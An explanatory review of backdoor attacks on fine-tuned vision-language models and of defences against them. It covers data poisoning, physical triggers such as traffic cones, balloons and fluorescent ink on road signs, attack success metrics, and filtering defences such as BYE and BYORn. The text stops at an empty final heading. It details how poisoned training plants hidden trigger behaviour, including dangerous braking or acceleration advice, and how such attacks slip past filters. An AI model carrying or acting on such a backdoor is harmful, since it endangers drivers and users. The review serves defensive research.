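# Defences against backdoors in fine-tuned vision-language models, and how they perform against physical triggers

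## What is a backdoor in a fine-tuned vision-language model, and where can a defender look for it?

A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and text, usually a question about the image, and produces text in reply. People use VLMs to caption photographs, answer questions about scans and documents and, after further training, control robots. Few users train a VLM from scratch. Most fine-tune a published model, which means they continue its training on a smaller set of examples from their own field.

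A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants during training and that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal, called the trigger. Without the trigger, the model behaves as its owner expects, so ordinary testing doesn't reveal the backdoor. The trigger may be a pattern in the image file or a real object in front of the camera.

A defender can filter the training examples, screen images while the model is running, inspect the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), try to reconstruct the trigger, or try to repair the model. Which of these options are available depends on how the backdoor got in and what the defender can access.

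### From an image to an answer

Most open VLMs have three parts: an image encoder, a small network called the projector, and a language model. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA, which follows this design and combines two existing systems, the CLIP image encoder and the Vicuna language model. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) still treats LLaVA as the minimal template for such models. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA's successor, LLaVA-1.5, which is old and small by 2026 standards but is still used in much of the research on backdoor defence.

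In an example from *Under the Skin* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a model receives a photograph of two cats and the question "What are those?" LLaVA-1.5 works on images of 336 by 336 pixels. Its encoder cuts the photograph into squares of 14 by 14 pixels. The resulting 24 by 24 grid has 576 patches, the count given in *Don't Ask the LLM* (2026), so an object that fills a tenth of the picture's width spans two or three patches. The encoder has 24 layers and the language model of the 7-billion-parameter version has 32, according to *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026). After the encoder's layers, each patch has its own list of numbers, called a feature vector. Each layer mixes information between patches, so the vector for the patch over a cat's ear also contains some information about the rest of the scene.

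The language model cannot use these vectors yet. It works on tokens, which are short pieces of text, each represented by a vector of fixed length. The projector converts every patch's features into a vector of that same length. In the original LLaVA it was a single matrix W:

H = W · Z

Here Z holds the patch features and H the resulting visual tokens. LLaVA-1.5 uses a two-layer network instead of the matrix. The 576 visual tokens then join the tokens of "What are those?" in one sequence. The language model uses this sequence to compute a probability for every possible next token, adds one token to the answer, and repeats until it has produced "two cats". Wang and colleagues point out that, after the projector, the language model handles visual tokens and word tokens in the same way. A few strange visual tokens can therefore affect the answer just as a few strange words in the question could.

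### Fine-tuning, and who does it

To train the original LLaVA, Liu and colleagues first trained only the projector, on 595,000 image-caption pairs. They then trained the projector and the language model together on 158,000 examples of instructions and answers. They kept the image encoder frozen in both stages.

Someone who adapts the finished model to a new task can get away with much less. One option is to tune the projector alone. Another is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which leaves a large weight matrix W as it was and learns a change to it in the form of two thin matrices:

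W′ = W + B · A

If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096, the change can be stored in 131,072 numbers, under 1% of the original. Many projects combine the two options. For example, *Comparison Visual Instruction Tuning* (2024) describes tuning LLaVA-1.5 through its projector and through LoRA on an otherwise frozen language model.

Tuning fewer weights does not prevent a backdoor. *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark of twelve attacks on two open models, compared backdoors planted through different parts of LLaVA-1.5. With 5% of the training examples poisoned and a small image patch as the trigger, the model gave the attacker's fixed refusal on 99.8% of triggered inputs when only the encoder was trained, 99.6% when only the language model was trained, and 99.5% with LoRA on the language model plus the projector. A subtler attack, which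 swapped one concept for another inside an otherwise normal answer, succeeded less often, at 41.4% through the encoder alone and 82.3% through the same LoRA set-up. In *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted six kinds of backdoor through the projector alone, and each worked at least 98.8% of the time on a standard question-answering test.

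Many users never run the training themselves. In fine-tuning as a service, as described in *Backdoor Cleaning without External Guidance in MLLM Fine-tuning* (Rong, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a customer uploads examples and the provider trains the model, so the customer needs no access to its parameters or architecture. Rong and colleagues are concerned with customers who upload poisoned data, whereas Zhang and colleagues, who use the same term for the setting, are concerned with a dishonest provider. The attacker in one paper is therefore the defender in the other, and a defence designed for the provider may be useless to the customer.

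### What the attacker plants

Let f(x, q) stand for the model's answer to image x and question q, and let x ⊕ t stand for the same image with the trigger t in it. Zhang and colleagues define a backdoored model by two conditions, which in slightly simpler notation are:

f(x, q) = o, the ordinary answer

f(x ⊕ t, q) = a, the attacker's output

With a physical trigger nobody edits the file, and x ⊕ t is simply a photograph of a scene that contains the object.

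A backdoor can do more than make a model output a fixed sentence. *BackdoorVLM* covers five goals: a stock refusal, a normal answer with the attacker's text at the end, compliance with harmful requests, the substitution of one concept for another, and a description of a different picture. A defender who searches for one suspicious phrase could easily miss a model that calls a dog a cat.

The most common way to plant a backdoor is to poison the training data. The attacker takes ordinary examples (x, q, o), adds the trigger to each image x and replaces each answer o with a. A training set of N examples with poisoning rate r contains r · N poisoned examples. Training then runs as usual, reducing the model's error on poisoned and clean examples alike. Learning to output a when the trigger appears is an easy way to reduce the error on the poisoned examples.

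The number of poisoned examples needed to implant a backdoor varies greatly with the trigger. At a rate of about 1%, the small patch in *BackdoorVLM* failed completely on LLaVA-1.5 for the refusal goal (0%), while a picture blended across the whole image succeeded 97.3% of the time. The benchmark's headline claim of over 90% success at 1% poisoning concerns triggers that involve text. Zhang and colleagues poisoned half of a 3,000-example set in their main experiments, while *A Patch-based Cross-view Regularized Framework for Backdoor Defense* (2026) assumes that a training batch holds at most one poisoned example. These settings are not equally hard tests of a defence, since a heavily poisoned model may well show clearer symptoms than a lightly poisoned one.

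An attacker who plants a backdoor creates a weakness in the model, whereas adversarial examples and jailbreaks, which are easy to confuse with backdoors, exploit weaknesses that are already there. NIST, the US standards institute, accordingly lists evasion and poisoning as separate kinds of attack. To make an adversarial example, an attacker leaves the model alone and searches for a change to the input that produces a wrong output. *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models* (Ye, Rong and colleagues, 2025) describes the targeted version as finding the modified input x′ that minimises the loss between the model's output f(x′) and the attacker's chosen answer. A jailbreak is an input that gets past a model's safety training and obtains output the developer meant to forbid.

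Unlike an adversarial example, a backdoor leaves evidence in the weights or the training data, at least in principle, that a defender can look for.

The categories overlap, since a backdoor can have a jailbreak as its goal. Wang and colleagues also show that an attacker who knows a model's text trigger can activate the same backdoor with a specially computed image, without changing the image encoder. Blocking the trigger word alone would therefore not make that model safe.

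### Three ways in

The defender is best placed when the attacker can only contribute poisoned training examples and does not control the training itself. The defender, usually the provider or a company that tunes its own model, holds the full training set, the trusted base model, the fine-tuned weights and the running system. They can therefore use every kind of defence, including removing suspicious examples, changing the training procedure so that the model does not learn the link between trigger and output, and running all the checks available after training. However, they do not know which examples are bad or what the trigger looks like, so Rong and colleagues sort the training set by the fine-tuned model's internal behaviour, without clean examples for comparison.

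The customer's position is much worse when the provider is malicious. The provider can add poisoned examples that the customer never sees, or change the training objective itself. Filtering the customer's own data doesn't help, because the poison isn't in that data. If the provider hands over the weights, the customer can inspect them, compare them with the published base model, and try to reconstruct the trigger or repair the model. These post-training methods typically assume full access to the weights and a small set of clean examples, according to the survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026).

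Zhang and colleagues also assume, in the defender's favour, that the attacker can alter only the parts that were open to tuning, because a checksum (a short fingerprint of a file) would expose any change to a public encoder or language model. That seems reasonable for projector or LoRA tuning of an open model. It does not hold when the provider fine-tunes all the weights, since legitimate training would change them too, or when the model is closed and there is no public original to compare against.

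Often the customer receives no weights, only a service to send images to. Ye and colleagues call this black-box access, meaning that the defender has only inputs and outputs. The customer can still blur or crop an image before sending it, or submit several versions and compare the answers, but cannot use every run-time defence. The method of Zhang and colleagues, for example, needs the attention values inside the language model, so only the model's operator can apply it.

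The third way a backdoor can enter is through a component that was compromised before the defender downloaded it. A developer may fine-tune with clean data and an honest procedure and still ship a backdoor. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes attacks through a shared image encoder, where tampering with the encoder alone carries the attacker's chosen behaviour into the models that others build on it. Freezing the encoder during fine-tuning, as developers usually do, would then leave the tampering in place. A survey of text-only models, *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), lists backdoors in pretrained weights that are present before any downstream tuning, and others that emerge only after the user fine-tunes. Testing the downloaded model would miss the second kind.

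This defender has the data and the weights but no trusted base model. Filtering the data won't help because the data is clean. If the backdoor is already in the base model, subtracting the base model's weights cancels it out, so the defender won't find it that way either. A checksum can only reveal tampering after publication, so it doesn't help if the publisher was the attacker. The remaining options are to screen inputs at run time, reconstruct the trigger or repair the model.

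### How researchers score attacks and defences

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's output. False activation rate is the share of inputs without the trigger that also produce that output. Clean utility is the model's score on its ordinary task when no trigger is present, such as answer accuracy or CIDEr, which measures how closely the model's captions match captions written by people.

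Two more rates describe a detector that flags suspicious inputs. Its true positive rate is the share of triggered inputs it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of clean inputs it flags. A false positive is an error by the detector, whereas false activation is an error by the model.

The counts below are invented.

| | 200 images with the trigger | 1,000 images without it |
|---|---|---|
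| Model gives the attacker's output | 190 | 5 |
| Model answers correctly | 8 | 780 |
| Detector flags the image | 180 | 50 |

The attack success rate is 190/200, or 95%. The false activation rate is 5/1,000, or 0.5%, and clean utility is 780/1,000, or 78%. The detector's true positive rate is 180/200, or 90%, and its false positive rate is 50/1,000, or 5%.

Suppose the operator refuses to answer whenever the detector flags an image. The detector missed 20 triggered images, and if 18 of those still produce the attacker's output, attack success falls to 18/200, or 9%. If the model would have answered correctly on 40 of the 50 wrongly flagged images, clean utility drops to 740/1,000, or 74%.

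A 5% false positive rate is a bigger problem when triggers are rare, as they presumably would be in real use, than in the table, where one image in six carries the trigger. If one image in 10,000 carries it, a million images contain 100 triggers. The detector catches 90 of them and raises 49,995 false alarms, about 555 for every trigger it catches.

An attack success rate also means little without the false activation rate. In the *BackdoorVLM* results, a LLaVA-1.5 model with a patch trigger and a jailbreak goal complied with harmful requests 32.3% of the time when the trigger was present and 26.1% of the time when it was absent. The original, unpoisoned model complied 35.6% of the time.

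The fair baseline for a backdoored model's clean utility is a model fine-tuned in the same way on clean data. LLaVA-1.5's caption score rose from 106.1 to about 126 after fine-tuning on poisoned data, but according to the benchmark, this score can shift when fine-tuning changes the style and format of the replies.

A detector usually computes a score for each input and flags everything above a threshold, so its true-positive and false-positive rates depend on the threshold chosen. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not. It is the probability that a randomly picked triggered input scores higher than a randomly picked clean one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect separation. For example, if three triggered images score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three clean ones score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the triggered image scores higher in eight of the nine possible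 pairs, and AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

A high AUROC does not guarantee a usable detector, because someone has to choose the threshold, normally from a handful of clean images. Zhang and colleagues report an AUROC close to 1 for their detector, but with only about ten clean images to calibrate it, they could claim only that the false positive rate was below roughly 20%.

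## How does a physical trigger differ from a pixel pattern?

An attacker using a pixel trigger has to change the image file after the camera records it and before the model receives it. This is easy for someone who uploads the file, but much harder when a car's camera sends the image straight to a computer in the same car. A physical trigger doesn't require access to the file, because the attacker can put an object in the camera's view.

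Researchers use the word "physical" loosely. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of over 500 papers on the safety of robots, vehicles and similar systems, describes digital attacks as changes to pixel values and physical attacks as manipulation of real-world signals, such as road signs. Yet its table of adversarial attacks on vision systems labels several attacks "physical" when the only test environment it lists for them is CARLA, a driving simulator, or Unreal Engine, software for rendering video games. A reader who sees only the label could easily assume that these attacks were tested with a real object and a real camera.

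### Four levels of realism

Four levels of realism help to keep such tests apart:

- A pixel trigger is a pattern that someone writes into the image file, such as a coloured square or faint noise.
- An edited-in object is a picture of an object, such as a balloon, that software inserts into a photograph.
- A photograph of a real object shows something that was really in front of the camera. The researcher then gives the photograph to the model as a file.
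- An object met live appears in front of the camera of a running system, such as a robot, which acts on what it sees.

Editing software sets the size, position and lighting of a balloon added to an image. A real balloon may be out of focus, in shadow or half hidden behind someone's arm. In a live test, the system's camera also records the balloon over many frames and from changing distances, and the system's own movements affect what the camera records next. Some experiments with robot arms test triggers under these live conditions.

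Pixel triggers remain common in new research. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses a typical one, a 20-by-20-pixel square that covers under 0.8% of the image. *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled* (2026) includes a much fainter trigger that changes no pixel value by more than 8 out of 255, and *FreqDoor* (2026) hides its trigger in the image's frequencies (the strength of its coarse and fine patterns).

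A pixel trigger can also look perfectly natural. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving*, used faint reflections of people, cars and other objects, like those on a windscreen. The backdoored models put a long, irrelevant passage before their answers, which would delay a driving decision. Each triggered image x′ came from the formula

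x′ = x + α · (r ⊗ k)

Here x is the original photograph, r is a picture of the reflected object, k is a filter that imitates a reflection, and α is a strength between 0.1 and 0.3. The reflection is added to the image file, so it is a pixel trigger. The attack's success rate ranged from 0% to 45.8%, depending on the model, the reflected object and the planted text. A real reflection would shift and fade as the car moved, and we can't tell from these results whether it would still activate the backdoor.

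### Physical and semantic are different properties

"Physical" describes how a trigger reaches the model, while "semantic" describes what the model recognises. If a model reacts to any red balloon, whatever its size or angle, the trigger is semantic. It is also physical if the balloon was in front of the camera, but not if it was edited into the picture. A printed sticker with a fixed abstract pattern is physical but not semantic, and faint noise is neither. *Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models with Stealthy Semantic Manipulation* (2025) plants semantic triggers through poisoned training data, which doesn't require a real object.

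The two properties cause trouble for different defences. If a camera cryptographically signed every image, the model's operator could detect any later change to the file. This would expose pixel triggers and edited-in objects, but not a real balloon. A filter that looks for one exact pixel pattern might catch the sticker, at least at a familiar distance and angle, but it would have little chance of catching a trigger that could be any red balloon.

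### A cone, a balloon and a football

*Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models* (Ni, Ye and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test with photographs of real objects. The attack, BadVLMDriver, used a traffic cone, a balloon, a football, a rose and a fire hydrant as triggers. It planted backdoors in LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, another open VLM. When the trigger appeared, the model was supposed to recommend sudden braking in some versions and sudden acceleration in others. The models only produced text, and no car acted on it.

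In their larger test, Ni and colleagues used software to insert the triggers into 1,000 held-out images from nuScenes, a collection of street scenes recorded from cars. On LLaVA-1.5, success rates ranged from 57.8% when a fire hydrant was meant to trigger acceleration to 89.5% when a balloon was. On MiniGPT-4, they ranged from 57.1% to 78.7%. False activation rates on the unedited images were between 0% and 3.7% across both models. Ordinary testing would have shown almost nothing wrong, since LLaVA-1.5 scored 79.83 on VQAv2, a standard question-answering test, before the attack and at least 79.55 after it.

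In this test, the same editing process produced the training images and the triggered test images, but the images used to measure false activation were unedited. A model that had learned to recognise traces of the editing software instead of balloons could therefore have scored well on both measures.

Photographs of real objects are a good way to rule this out because they contain no such traces. Ni and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5 on 100 photographs of people holding red balloons, 25 of footballs and 25 of traffic cones. They took some themselves and found others online.

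| Trigger and planted advice | Edited-in object: success | Edited-in test: false activation | Photograph of a real object: success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cone, brake | 89.3% | 3.7% | 70% |
| Cone, accelerate | 87.6% | 1.6% | 65% |
| Balloon, brake | 80.4% | 0.3% | 70% |
| Balloon, accelerate | 89.5% | 1.1% | 92% |
| Football, brake | 70.5% | 1.1% | 92% |
| Football, accelerate | 65.2% | 0.5% | 92% |

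The backdoor responds to real objects, so editing traces can't be the whole explanation. But results with edited-in objects didn't reliably predict results with photographs of real ones. In the photographs, the attack's success rate was about 20 percentage points lower with the cone and more than 20 points higher with the football. The scenes also differed, so the footballs may have been larger or easier to see in the photographs. Ni and colleagues report that the attack tended to fail in cluttered scenes, such as one with many bicycles.

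The paper gives no false activation rate for photographs, which is a serious gap. Weaker versions of its attack succeeded on at least 95% of images with edited-in objects, but the model also gave the dangerous advice on 34.9% to 100% of images without a trigger. The low false activation rates in the table suggest that the final version doesn't share this fault, but a fair comparison would need photographs of similar scenes without the balloon, football or cone.

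The two cone figures also don't fit the stated sample of 25 photographs. Each photograph is worth 4 percentage points, so the balloon's 92% is 23 photographs, but the cone's 70% and 65% would be 17.5 and 16.25. The cone figures would fit a sample of 20 (14 and 13 successes), though this is only a guess. A second version of the preprint followed three days after the first, in April 2024. The paper's listing at an ICML workshop repeats only the 92% balloon figure, and the project page has no corrected table, so the discrepancy remains unresolved. The edited-in results have a smaller discrepancy, as a later table in the paper gives 83.3% for the balloon with acceleration instead of 89.5%.

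Even the possible success rates are imprecise. With 23 successes in 25 photographs, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 75% to 98%. With 92 successes in 100, it runs from about 85% to 96%. Both intervals assume the photographs are a random sample of real scenes, which they aren't.

### Graffiti and fluorescent ink

*Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) presents GLA, an attack on two versions of DriveVLM, a small model that answers questions about the views from a car's six cameras. The trigger combines graffiti on a surface such as a building wall with a question in Chinese instead of English. The paper describes this trigger as physically realisable, but the test used software to paint the graffiti into existing nuScenes images.

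The attack succeeded on average 86.7% of the time on the smaller model and 90% on the larger one, with false activation rates of 0.19% and 0%. Most of this success comes from the language of the question. The Chinese question alone succeeded 85% of the time on the smaller model and 95% on the larger, while the graffiti alone succeeded 30% and 11.7% of the time. For comparison, an ordinary patch in the image file, one of the standard attacks in the same paper, succeeded 28.3% and 36.7% of the time.

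At the lowest poisoning rate, 2.5% of the training examples, the larger model gave the attacker's output on 5% of the images with graffiti and 6.15% of the inputs without the trigger, so the graffiti had no useful effect. With 10% poisoning, the smaller model gave the attacker's output on 65% of the images with graffiti. All the success rates in the paper are multiples of 5%, which would fit a test with as few as 20 triggered inputs, so even the larger differences deserve some caution.

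A filter that translated every question into English might stop most of the GLA attack without checking the image for the trigger on the wall. A defender could easily mistake this for a successful defence against a physical trigger.

The evidence for fluorescent ink is stronger. In *FIGhost*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) painted a heart on real traffic signs with ink that is invisible in ordinary light and turns red under an ultraviolet lamp. An attacker can therefore switch the trigger on from a distance, and the sign looks normal once the lamp is off. The backdoors were meant to make a model overlook a sign, read a blank sign as a stop sign, or mistake another sign for a stop sign.

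Yuan and colleagues used a phone to take 104 photographs of real signs with the trigger present, then uploaded them to the models. The camera and the lamp were both 5 metres from the sign. The attack success rate was 95.2% to 100% on LLaVA-1.5 and 94.2% to 99.0% on MiniGPT-4. They acknowledge that they evaluated the AI component and not a complete vehicle.

It also measured how light, fog and distance affect the attack. For the attack that turns another sign into a stop sign, success on LLaVA-1.5 fell from 100% at 1,000 lux (a measure of how much light falls on a surface) to 90.4% at 3,000 lux, because brighter surroundings wash out the glow. On MiniGPT-4 it fell from 96.2% to 83.7%. Fog reduced success on LLaVA-1.5 to 87.5%. Beyond about 20 metres from the sign, the attack became much less reliable on all the models.

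These figures may overstate how well the ink works in daylight. Success on LLaVA-1.5 was 96.2% in sunny weather, which is higher than at 3,000 lux, even though outdoor daylight is usually far brighter than that. It isn't clear why. The paper also reports no false activation rate for the VLMs. It finds that the attack only slightly changes the wording of their replies to clean images, but this doesn't show how they would react to a heart-shaped sticker or ordinary red graffiti.

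### What changes for a defender

The most obvious change is that the trigger no longer has one appearance. For a simple pixel patch, an attacker can write

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · p

where p is the patch and m is a mask with the value 1 where the patch goes and 0 everywhere else. The patch has the same size and colours in every image. It need not stay in the same place, though: the attack in *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* still worked when the patch moved to a random position in each image. Blocking one corner of the picture is therefore inadequate even against some pixel triggers.

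A real object has no fixed p. Consider a balloon 30 cm wide and a camera with a 60-degree field of view. At a distance of d metres, the camera sees a strip of the scene about 1.15 · d metres wide. If software shrinks the full frame to the 336 pixels of LLaVA-1.5, the width of the balloon in pixels is

336 · 0.3 / (1.15 · d)

This gives 44 pixels at 2 metres, 18 at 5 metres and 4 at 20 metres. The model divides images into 14-pixel patches, so the balloon is about three patches wide at 2 metres and less than a third of a patch wide at 20 metres. Turning the object or putting it in shadow also changes how it looks. A defender who reconstructs one pattern from the model may have found only one view of the trigger, and one who tests a suspect object at a single distance may wrongly conclude that it is harmless.

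Methods that clean up small details in an image are also less promising. Yuan and colleagues applied JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, to all their images, including those used for training. The attack still succeeded 100% of the time on LLaVA-1.5 and 96.2% of the time on MiniGPT-4. Training on compressed images gave the backdoor a chance to adapt, but compression was unlikely to remove the trigger anyway, because a glowing red heart is a large feature.

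The second difficulty is that the trigger object belongs in the scene. A coloured square in the corner of a street photograph is out of place, and a defender can delete it without losing anything useful. Traffic cones mark real hazards, so a filter that erased every cone would block the backdoor but might cause a self-driving car to drive into roadworks.

The planted answer can also seem plausible. In one example from Ni and colleagues, the clean model's answer is to slow down to keep a safe distance from a cone, while the planted answer is to brake suddenly. Someone who read the planted answer without seeing the road couldn't be sure that anything was wrong.

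Physical triggers, unlike a particular pattern of noise, can also appear by accident. Children carry balloons near roads, and red hearts are common in graffiti, which is partly why Yuan and colleagues chose a red heart as a trigger. If a child's balloon makes a car accelerate, the usual measures don't count this as false activation, because the trigger is in the image. A deployed model could therefore have a false activation rate of zero and still cause accidents with no attacker nearby. Measurements don't always separate false activation from responses to the trigger object either. Street scenes in nuScenes include ordinary traffic cones, so some of the 3.7% false activation for the cone may be the backdoor responding to cones that were already there.

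Accidental triggering can also help the defender, because a large and varied test set of real photographs might happen to include the trigger. This is practically impossible with an optimised noise pattern. The tester would still have to notice the odd answers and work out what the images had in common, which is easier when a balloon makes a model recommend acceleration than when a cone makes it brake a little too hard.

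A physical trigger also constrains the attacker, because it has to be large and distinct enough for the camera to record. The results for distance and bright light suggest that the attack succeeds less often when it isn't. Noise that changes pixel values by at most 8 in 255 would probably not survive printing, changing light and a second camera. The fluorescent heart is invisible before the attack, but it has to glow brightly enough during the attack for a camera to see, and a person looking at the sign could see it too.

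## Can poisoned examples be found before or during fine-tuning?

A provider checking a customer's training images might notice a recurring black square, but would have little reason to question a photograph of a traffic cone paired with the answer "brake".

The provider can delete examples that look poisoned, replace their suspicious answers, or train on everything in a way that makes the link between trigger and answer harder to learn. Each approach relies on an assumption about how poisoned examples differ from clean ones. These assumptions are fairly safe when the trigger is a black square, but much less so when it is a physical object such as a cone.

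### Deleting examples by where the model looks

Rong and colleagues call their filter Believe Your Eyes (BYE). It relies on attention, which determines how much weight a language model gives each earlier token when it produces the next one. In a VLM, those tokens include visual tokens, so the attention weights roughly show which parts of the image the model is using. On clean images, they found that attention was spread over the relevant parts of the scene. On triggered images, a backdoored model's attention concentrated on the trigger in some layers. They call this concentration attention collapse.

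BYE works as follows:

1. Fine-tune the model on the whole suspect dataset. The model has to learn the backdoor before its attention can reveal it.
2. Run every training example through this model. In each layer, record how much attention goes to each visual token at the moment the answer begins.
3. Compute the entropy of each attention map, a measure of how spread out it is.
4. Keep only the layers in which the entropies fall into two distinct groups.
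5. Average each example's entropy over those layers, split the examples into two groups again, and delete the group with low entropy.
6. Fine-tune again on the remaining examples, presumably starting from the original model, since the first fine-tuned one contains the backdoor.

The entropy of one attention map is

H = −Σ Aₜ · log Aₜ

Here Aₜ is the share of attention on visual token t, and the shares add up to 1. For an image with four visual tokens, the entropy is highest when each gets a share of 0.25, at log 4, or about 1.39 with natural logarithms. If one token gets 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, the entropy is about 0.17. LLaVA-1.5 has 576 visual tokens, so its maximum entropy is about 6.36.

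To choose the layers, BYE fits two bell curves to the entropies in each layer and measures how far apart they are:

separation = |μ₁ − μ₂| / √(σ₁² + σ₂²)

The μs are the centres of the two curves and the σs are their standard deviations. BYE keeps a layer if the separation is at least 2. If both standard deviations are 0.6, centres at 5 and 3 give a separation of about 2.4, so BYE would keep the layer. It would discard a layer with centres at 5 and 4.5, where the separation is only about 0.6.

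The choice of layers strongly affects how many of the examples BYE flags are actually poisoned. When Rong and colleagues used every layer on one dataset, the share was 48.1%. With a threshold of 2, it was 98.8%. With a threshold of 3, no layer qualified, so the filter couldn't work. Results were similar for thresholds from 1 to 2.5, which is reassuring because a real defender couldn't check the choice against the true list of poisoned examples, as Rong and colleagues could.

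### How well BYE works on patches

Rong and colleagues tested BYE on two open VLMs, LLaVA-1.5 (7 billion parameters) and InternVL2.5 (8 billion). They fine-tuned both with LoRA and poisoned 10% of the training examples. The default trigger was a black square in the centre of the image, with sides one-sixteenth the length of the image's shorter side. The planted answer was a fixed phrase such as "Backdoor Attack!".

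The datasets were ScienceQA (school science questions), IconQA (questions about diagrams), RSVQA (questions about satellite images) and Flickr30k (captions for everyday photographs). In the table, precision is the share of flagged examples that were poisoned, and recall is the share of poisoned examples that BYE flagged. Clean utility is accuracy for the question sets and CIDEr for Flickr30k. The arrows compare training on all the data with training on the data after BYE filtered it.

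| Model and dataset | Precision | Recall | Attack success | Clean utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, ScienceQA | 98.8% | 94.7% | 97.3% → 0.05% | 91.7 → 89.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5, IconQA | 99.9% | 86.4% | 87.9% → 0% | 80.5 → 83.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5, Flickr30k | 95.8% | 80.3% | 82.8% → 1.4% | 71.0 → 70.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5, RSVQA | 99.8% | 99.4% | 99.9% → 0% | 72.0 → 72.8 |
| InternVL2.5, ScienceQA | 92.4% | 97.9% | 97.1% → 9.0% | 91.5 → 92.1 |
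| InternVL2.5, IconQA | 98.9% | 91.0% | 92.1% → 6.9% | 90.0 → 90.0 |
| InternVL2.5, Flickr30k | 95.7% | 82.0% | 76.6% → 12.4% | 48.6 → 47.2 |
| InternVL2.5, RSVQA | 99.1% | 99.8% | 99.8% → 7.2% | 65.2 → 66.1 |

These strong results don't depend on finding every poisoned example. The Flickr30k training set had 10,000 examples, 1,000 of them poisoned. On LLaVA-1.5, BYE missed about 197 of the poisoned examples, yet the retrained model gave the attacker's output on only 1.4% of triggered images. But deleting a fifth of the data at random left attack success on ScienceQA at 97.1%, because about the same share of the remaining data was poisoned.

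The InternVL2.5 results are harder to explain. On RSVQA, BYE missed about two of the 1,000 poisoned examples, but attack success after retraining was still 7.2%. Two examples seem far too few to plant a backdoor that works that often, and "Backdoor Attack!" is an unlikely answer to a question about a satellite image. The comparison doesn't include a model fine-tuned only on clean data and then tested with the black square, which would show whether some of the 7.2% comes from the scoring.

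On ScienceQA, Rong and colleagues also moved the square to random positions, replaced it with a checkerboard, and scattered several patches over a grid to draw attention in different directions. Attack success after BYE stayed at or below 1.2% in all three tests. The scattered patches were the hardest to find, with a recall of 88.6% and a precision of 78.8%, so about one in five flagged examples was clean.

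All of these triggers are patches written into the image file. Rong and colleagues claim that BYE can also detect triggers that vary in meaning, but they didn't test one. They also didn't test a faint picture blended across the whole image, which has no single region for the model's attention to collapse onto. This omission is serious because blended pictures can work at poisoning rates too low for a small patch.

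Every experiment also used a poisoning rate of 10%, so the results don't show how well BYE works at lower rates. BYE needs enough poisoned examples to form a visible group of their own. At a rate of 0.1%, a dataset of 10,000 examples would contain only ten poisoned ones, and the two bell curves BYE fits could easily describe ordinary variation in the clean images instead. *EntropyScan* (2026) covers rates from 0.01% to 5%, but it uses attention entropy to judge whether a whole model has a backdoor, so it doesn't show whether BYE could pick out individual examples at those rates.

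It would also be useful to know what BYE does with a dataset that contains no poison at all. If the dataset mixes close-ups of single objects with wide street scenes, attention might fall into two groups for perfectly innocent reasons, and BYE would then delete the close-ups. The separation threshold should make this less likely, but the published tests don't include such a dataset. (Attention can also help to screen single images after deployment, where there is no training set to sort into groups.)

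### Replacing answers that don't fit

Unlike BYE, which looks at how the model handles the image, *BYORn* ("Bootstrap Your Own Responses"; Sabolić, Oršić and colleagues, 2026) looks at whether the answer makes sense. It assumes that a planted answer is often implausible for its image and question, and it uses a pretrained model to judge plausibility.

A language model assigns a probability to any answer, so a poisoned answer can stand out as improbable even if nobody has noticed a trigger in the photograph. Suppose a training example shows two cats, with the question "What are those?". A pretrained model might give "two cats" a probability of 0.3 and "Backdoor Attack!" a probability of less than one in a billion (these numbers are invented).

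During fine-tuning, BYORn replaces the suspicious answer with one that the model generates itself, such as "two cats". The advantage over deleting the example is that the triggered image stays in the training set with an ordinary answer, so the model learns that the trigger doesn't affect the answer.

Sabolić and colleagues also give a mathematical justification. Ideally, training would minimise the clean risk R(θ), the average error that a model with weights θ makes on clean examples. The provider can't compute this directly without knowing which examples are clean. According to *BYORn*, the gradient of the method's objective (the direction in which training adjusts the weights) matches that of an estimated upper bound U(θ), where

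R(θ) ≤ U(θ)

If training makes U small, R has to be small too. A small R suggests good clean utility, but it doesn't show that the model is secure, because a backdoored model can do well on clean examples while its backdoor still works every time. The protection has to come from replacing the planted answers.

The listed clean results for BYORn are CIDEr scores of 90.9 on COCO captioning, 62 on Flickr30k captioning and 149.4 on describing the differences between two images, and 88.9% accuracy on ScienceQA. According to the conference abstract, BYORn has a better trade-off between clean performance and attack success than earlier defences, and also works against adaptive attackers, who know the defence and design the poison to get past it. The abstract doesn't include attack success rates or specify the triggers, so this claim is hard to compare with the results for BYE.

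The assumption could fail if the pretrained model assigns a low probability to a correct answer, such as a rare diagnosis. This is a particular risk because people fine-tune a model when it doesn't yet perform well in their field. Replacing the correct answer with the model's own guess would defeat the purpose of the training. The method also needs a trustworthy pretrained model, since one with the same backdoor might assign the planted answer a high probability.

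Second, an attacker can write planted answers that mostly fit the image. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* presents TrojVLM, an attack that inserts the attacker's text into an otherwise faithful description of the image. A related attack, VLOOD, trains the model to keep its poisoned output consistent with the image. If a caption has twenty words and the attacker added three, a score averaged over the whole caption might look normal. Both attacks change the training objective, so they suit a malicious provider, who wouldn't run BYORn anyway. But a customer who can only upload data could still write such captions by hand.

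### Training on everything, but resisting the shortcut

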